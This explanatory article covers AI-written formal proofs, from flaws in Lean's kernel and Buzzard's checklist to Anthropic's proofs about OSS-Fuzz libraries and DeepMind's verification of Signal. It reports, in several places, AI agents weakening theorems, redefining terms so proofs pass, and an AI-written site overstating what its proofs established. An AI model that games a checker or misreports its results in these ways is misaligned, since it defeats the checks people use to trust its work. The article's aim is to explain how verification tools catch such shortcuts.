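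People already rely on these tools. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. But one of the largest projects has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current method of running outside checkers can't cope with that size.

Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a flaw in Lean unless somebody asked it to, so forged proofs of this kind seem, so far, to come from people who set out to make them. Agents do take simpler shortcuts, however, such as weakening a theorem.

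### Where each fault belongs

A person who runs lean-zip relies on everything in this table.

| Part | What has to be true | Faults found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem and its definitions | They describe what users need | None, but the theorem covers only data under one gigabyte that lean-zip itself compressed |
| Code without theorems | It works anyway | The archive reader's crash (April) |
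| Lean's logic | Its rules can't lead to a contradiction | None |
| Axioms | They are true | The false axiom from compiled evaluation (September) |
| The official kernel | It rejects every invalid proof | The flaw behind the Collatz "disproof", and several others (July) |
| The second checker | It catches what the kernel misses | nanoda's separate flaw (July) |
| The compiler and built-in functions | Compiled code matches its definitions | The text-cutting function (September) |
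| The runtime | It manages memory and files correctly | The memory fault (April) |
| The operating system and processor | They run the program correctly | None in these cases |

Strictly speaking, the archive reader isn't in the trusted base, because the theorem would be true however faulty it was. Users who unpack archives still depend on that code.

The kernel flaws got the most attention, but the April faults would have been more dangerous to a company that used lean-zip. An attacker can exploit the archive reader or the runtime just by sending a file, whereas exploiting a kernel flaw requires getting the company to accept software with a forged proof. The new checkers make proofs harder to forge, but they don't check the compiler or the runtime that lean-zip uses. De Moura says the FRO wants to verify parts of the compiler too.

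### Buzzard's four questions

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote the Xena blog's November guide to AI-written Lean proofs. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reproduces the four questions, which are given here in Buzzard's words with a way to answer each:

1. **"Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?"** Read the theorem and every definition it depends on.
2. **"Does the code compile?"** Build it yourself, in a sandbox, because unfamiliar code could delete your files.
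3. **"Does the code prove the theorem as stated?"** List the axioms, and use comparator to check that nobody has changed the meaning of the statement.
4. **"Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?"** Run up-to-date versions of several independent checkers.

For the first question, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers fails because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this quickly in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it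 did, but a reader could easily assume so.

The second question can take a lot of computing power to answer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Comparator helps with the third question. It starts from a file that a person trusts, which contains the theorem's statement but not its proof. According to a copy of the tool's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, it checks that the AI's version uses the same definitions in the statement and relies only on axioms the person has allowed. This would catch an agent that redefined "greatest" to make a theorem easier to prove, and it would reject the extra axiom in September's false proof.

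The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. That is a sensible default even when the agent probably meant no harm, since people can automate most of the last three checks.

The first question still takes judgment to answer, and it may be where most claims go wrong. Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, checked 26 of its own Lean files against all four questions. Six checkers accepted every file, and two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean. But the site's pages overstated what the files proved in 13 places. Agents compared the pages with the files, so they may have missed some overstatements.

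lean-zip could pass all four of Buzzard's checks and still have had both of the April faults. Buzzard wrote the questions for mathematics, where a theorem is the finished product. Software needs a fifth: does the compiled program behave as the definitions in the proof require? The most direct way to answer it is to prove theorems about the compiled code itself.

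## Machine proofs about compiled code: 123 open-source libraries and Signal

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification a normal part of software engineering (Kleppmann, 2025). He illustrated how much work verification used to take with seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach). In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C. Proving that they met their specification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of C. At that rate, proving OpenAI's million-line product correct would take about 2,300 person-years.

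Writing proofs was also slow in practice. The seL4 team spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the kernel, according to the team's retrospective, which security engineer Adam Langley cites in *We have proof automation now* (2026). Langley also describes working for hours on a proof and then discovering that the statement is false.

Kleppmann argued that most companies had been right not to bother proving their code correct. Bugs usually cost less than the proofs that would remove them, partly because users bear much of the cost. (The EU's new directive shifts some of that cost to manufacturers.) He expected language models to change this because a made-up proof does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the agent tries again. Once agents could write proofs without expert guidance, people could stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine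 code compilers produce. They would still have to get the specification right, and engineers would have to realize that proofs had become affordable.

Within a year, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both published proofs far longer than seL4's. The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

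Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods. Nicholas Carlini, who ran the C compiler experiment, was one of the researchers. They needed specifications for a large number of existing programs, and found them in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each library in OSS-Fuzz comes with short fuzz tests that pass machine-generated data to it. A simple one looks like this, though `read_document` is an invented name:

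```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    read_document(data, size);    // give the library these bytes
    return 0;                     // finish normally
}
```

The first line accepts a sequence of bytes of any length, and the second passes it to the library. The test already contains most of a specification, because it defines the inputs and any crash counts as a failure. To turn it into a theorem, the researchers replaced "the inputs the fuzzer tried" with "every input up to a size limit":

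```
for every sequence of bytes smaller than 64 MB:
    the compiled program exits normally,
    with no crash, memory fault or failed assertion
```

An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code, and the program stops if the condition is false. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer that tried a million inputs every second for a century would test about three quadrillion, a number with only 16 digits.

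A proof can cover all inputs because it deals with them in groups. It uses a mathematical model of the processor, which describes how each instruction changes the memory and the registers, the small stores that hold the numbers the processor is working on. For each point in the program, the agent finds a fact that is true whatever the input. In a loop, this fact is called an invariant. The agent then proves that the next instruction preserves the facts that later steps need.

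Suppose a program counts the letters in a name, adds one for an end marker, and reserves that many bytes. It stores the total in a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 65,535. To prove that copying the name is safe, the agent has to show that the reserved space is at least as long as the name. This holds for shorter names, but with 65,535 letters the total wraps around to zero, so the program reserves nothing and then copies the whole name into memory it doesn't own. The agent can't finish the proof, and the step where it gets stuck points to an input that breaks the program. Anyone can run the program on that input to confirm the bug. A fuzzer that only tried inputs of up to 4,096 bytes would miss it.

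### What Claude proved and what it found

Claude proved such theorems for 239 fuzz tests across 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. They are written for Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq.

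During this work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report. One was a memory fault in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML documents, and others were logic errors. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

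For now, the bug fixes probably help more people than the theorems do, because a fix to the C source code applies on every processor. The theorems describe programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors that few laptops or phones use, and combined in advance with musl, a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a larger C library called glibc that the computer loads when the program starts. Compiling the same source code for those processors produces different instructions, which the theorems don't cover.

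The theorems also don't cover programs that do several things at once, hardware faults, or functions that no fuzz test reaches. Most importantly, a program can return the wrong answer without crashing. The bank's faulty transfer function could pass a fuzz test with both its faults, since taking money from the wrong account is ordinary arithmetic. A no-crash theorem covers damaged and malicious files, but a decompressor that returned nonsense could still satisfy it. The theorem about lean-zip has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

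Claude also proved a stronger property of the zlib code in the Linux kernel, that it follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. Because the proof is based on the standard, it should also cover files compressed by other programs, which lean-zip's main theorem does not cover.

### More proof than seL4, for a weaker result

OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof has 23 lines per line of C, but a line of C usually compiles to several instructions. If it compiles to three, Claude needed about 100 lines of proof per line of C, more than four times as many as the seL4 team.

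The seL4 team also proved much more per line. Its theorem establishes that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, not just that it doesn't crash. But its original proof was about C source code, and reasoning about individual machine instructions takes more steps. Claude also had no reason to be brief because nobody needs to read its proofs, whereas people write short proofs partly because they have to maintain them.

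Length still matters when computers check proofs. Together, the Rocq proofs are more than three times the size of the Lean project that was too big for outside checkers. But they are many separate proofs, so a company that uses one library has to recheck only that library's proofs.

### What it takes to reach an ordinary computer

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have tried to extend such proofs from RISC-V to the kinds of computers people own. They began in mid-September 2026, using AI models with expert guidance, and published a first result six weeks later. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof that covers every run of a small x86 program that uses glibc, from when Linux starts it until it exits.

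Most of the difficulty came from code the programmer never sees. Before a simple program begins its own work, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many different instructions as musl does on RISC-V. The musl function for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions, four of which are jumps to another part of the code. The version glibc chose on Zellic's machine takes 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, because it was optimised for speed.

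The result depends on many conditions. The processor must match the one in Zellic's test machine, Linux must not refuse requests for memory, and nothing outside may interfere with the program. The theorem also allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, as long as it behaves correctly once its own code begins. The program does only one thing at a time and includes its own copy of glibc, so the result does not yet cover software as most people run it. Still, the work took six weeks, when it would once have taken a research group years.

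### What DeepMind proved about Signal

Google DeepMind chose a program where a crash is the least of the worries. Signal is a messaging app that encrypts conversations so that only the people in them can read them, and its core library, libsignal, handles the encryption. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved four properties of that library's compiled code:

| Property | What it means |
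|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | When two people start a conversation, nobody else learns the key they agree on |
| Authentication | A message comes from the person it appears to come from |
| Forward secrecy | Someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to decrypt older messages |
| Post-compromise security | After a theft of keys, the conversation becomes private again once the two phones have exchanged new ones |

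The last two are possible because Signal keeps replacing its keys, using a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet. The handshake and the ratchet both include methods designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

AlphaProof Code separates writing the specification from writing the proof. A person works with one agent to write the specification in Lean and then approves it. A team of other agents looks for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification. It would therefore reject a proof from an agent that weakened the theorem to make it easier to prove, as several did in the benchmark tests.

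The announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives the proof's length as over three million lines, while the technical paper gives about 6.5 million. The two figures may measure different things. In the technical paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions, including the model of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design used in most phones. This number matters more to a reader because those lines have to be right for the theorems to mean anything. At the pace of the reviewers in Khojah and colleagues' experiment, reading them once would take 57 hours, and checking definitions of cryptography is surely slower than reading simple Python.

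That is a lot to read, but the proof is 250 times as long, and much of the reading has to be done only once. Leip points out, in discussing Zellic's work, that the model of a processor is the same for every program that runs on it, so each new project has to add only its own specification.

Proofs about encryption also depend on assumptions about attackers, and cryptographers use two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof treats encryption as a perfect lock that nobody can open without the key. A computational proof is more realistic because the attacker can also guess and calculate, but it assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in the time available. Chaudhuri and colleagues give proofs of both kinds. If somebody found a fast way to solve those problems, the theorems would still be valid, but they would no longer show that messages are secure.

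The proof doesn't cover the app that people install, which could still show a message under the wrong contact's name. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that DeepMind compiled a small program that uses libsignal to set up two-person conversations and exchange messages, and proved the properties for that program. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists other omissions: group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, and side channels, such as small differences in running time that give away a secret.

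According to the same article, DeepMind calls this the first formal verification, by any method, of the implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim only that nobody had previously connected a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Their claim is safer, since Kleppmann had already listed a set of cryptographic protocols among verified systems. The word "unmodified" matters because older projects often wrote new code designed to be easy to prove.

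The agents found no new flaws in the parts of Signal they covered. Experts had been studying that code for years, so this is less surprising than the hundreds of bugs in the OSS-Fuzz libraries. With no new flaws to fix, the project mainly provides assurance, which is harder to value than a list of repairs.

### People wrote most of this code

People wrote the 123 libraries, the kernel's zlib code and libsignal. These projects show that agents can prove things about human-written code, but they are only indirect evidence about code that agents write.

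A proof checker works the same way whoever wrote the program, so in principle the same methods should work on code written by AI. The specifications may be harder to get, though. In OSS-Fuzz, the fuzz tests existed before Claude tried to prove anything, so Claude couldn't choose easy ones. An agent that writes a new library, its fuzz tests and its proofs could leave the riskiest function out of the tests and still produce a valid theorem about the safe parts. Someone would have to check that the tests reach all the functions that outsiders can call. That list is short, and a tool that records which code a test runs could do part of the checking.

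Claude wrote one substantial program of its own in the Anthropic project, a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python, and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. The proof can't establish that the description itself is right, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed 99.95% of the time and differed on about 850 programs. OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases.

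This is encouraging, but the interpreter, like the C compiler, was an unusually convenient project because the researchers already had a real program to compare it with. The proof is also weaker than those about compiled code because Verus checks the Rust source, so anyone who runs the interpreter has to trust the Rust compiler and the solver.

### Has verification gone mainstream?

The programmer Alperen Keles agreed with Kleppmann's prediction in December 2025 and now thinks it has come true. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) points to a rush of new verification companies and to the leaders of several coding tools who now talk about proofs. But he says people mean very different things by "formally verified", and that hearing the phrase gives him little confidence in a system.

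His caution seems better founded than his verdict. The largest proofs came from companies that make AI models and can run them on a huge scale, and talk among toolmakers doesn't show that a payroll company has proved anything. "Verified" can now mean that software meets a full specification, as seL4 does, that a library won't crash on a RISC-V processor, or that a messaging library keeps secrets from an attacker who can't time its operations. A customer who sees the word on a product needs to ask which guarantee it refers to.

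Kleppmann's technical forecast has held up better. Agents now write proofs that once required years of expert work, and invalid attempts mostly do no harm. He was too optimistic in calling it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, given the flaws people found in Lean's kernel in July.

### Does the programming language still matter?

If agents can prove properties of compiled C, a team might see little reason to learn Vera or Lean. Much of the software in use today is written in C, and verifying it as it stands avoids a rewrite that would cost money and introduce new bugs. The method also works for any language, including assembly written by hand for speed.

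Proving theorems about compiled code also avoids the mistakes that agents make when they translate a program before proving things about it, because the theorems concern the bytes that run. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI model wrote a formal description of ZooKeeper, a system that helps groups of servers agree, that kept old votes the real code overwrites. In the benchmark they cite, AI-written descriptions were almost always valid in form but matched the real code only about 46% of the time. Proofs about compiled code still rely on a model of the processor, which could contain mistakes, but many projects share that model, so its errors are more likely to be found.

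The choice of language still affects how much there is to prove. Much of what Claude established with 180 million lines is protection against memory faults, and Lean or ordinary Rust provides most of that protection automatically, as the attack on lean-zip's archive reader suggested. These languages don't prevent every crash. Rust stops a program that tries to read past the end of a list, and a no-crash theorem would count that as a failure. But a program that stops is usually much less dangerous than one that lets an attacker overwrite its memory. For new software, it would be wasteful to choose C and then have an agent prove what another language's compiler checks in seconds.

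Languages designed for proof also give an agent quicker feedback. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote security software in SPARK. When SPARK's prover can't establish that a function meets its contract, it reports which condition failed, often with a counterexample, and the agent tries again. The researchers added other checks for faults the proofs didn't cover. They compared outputs with published correct answers, connected the software to independent programs such as OpenSSH, and used timing tools to check that its speed didn't reveal secrets. Signal would need timing checks just as much, so neither a special language nor a proof about compiled code removes the need for tests.

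The case for a good language is strongest when people have to read the specification. "The program doesn't crash" means the same thing for every library, so the researchers could state it once and reuse it 239 times. A rule about bank accounts is different. In the contract for the transfer function, one line is enough:

```
new balance of source = old balance of source - amount
```

A compiled program stores accounts and balances as numbered bytes. A theorem about the program therefore needs definitions, for example that an account's balance is the number stored in eight particular bytes, at an address the program calculates from the account number. An agent can write these definitions, and the rule itself can still look simple. But a person has to check the definitions, because a mistake could make the rule refer to the wrong bytes. In a language with contracts, the compiler connects balances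 to bytes, so people have less to read but must trust the compiler.

A team could also combine the two. People would approve a readable contract, a compiler would produce the program, and an agent would prove that the compiled instructions meet the contract. Someone would still need to check how the contract's terms relate to the bytes, but a project could define that relationship once for a whole language, much as DeepMind defined the processor once. This suggests that a language's value will depend more on how well people can read its specifications and less on how easily a solver can handle its code. Fedorin, writing a month after Anthropic published its proofs, still thinks programmers need a mainstream language built for verification.

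Keeping the proofs up to date is the least tested part of this approach. Changing one line of C can alter instructions throughout a compiled program, and so can a new version of the compiler, even if the source stays the same. If a library has ten releases a year and its developers compile each one for three kinds of processor with two compilers, they would need 60 proofs a year about compiled code, compared with ten about the source.

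Proofs about source code break too. De Moura started Lean in 2013 partly because solver-based proofs were fragile, according to slides from Lean (2026). The seL4 team responded with what it called proof engineering, arranging proofs so that a change to the code would disturb as little of them as possible. Langley suggests that people may need to worry much less about this once agents can rewrite the proofs.

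That is plausible when the theorem stays the same. If a new version of libexpat reads documents faster, it still must not crash, so an agent can redo the proof and nobody has to read anything new. Whether developers do this for every release or only for major ones then depends on the price of computing. But if a bank changes its software to let customers overdraw by €200, the old theorem, that no account ever falls below zero, becomes false, and the agent's proof will fail. An agent told only to make the proof pass might remove the new feature or weaken the theorem. Somebody at the bank has to confirm that the failure was expected and approve a new rule, which is safer if the rule is written in a language they can read.
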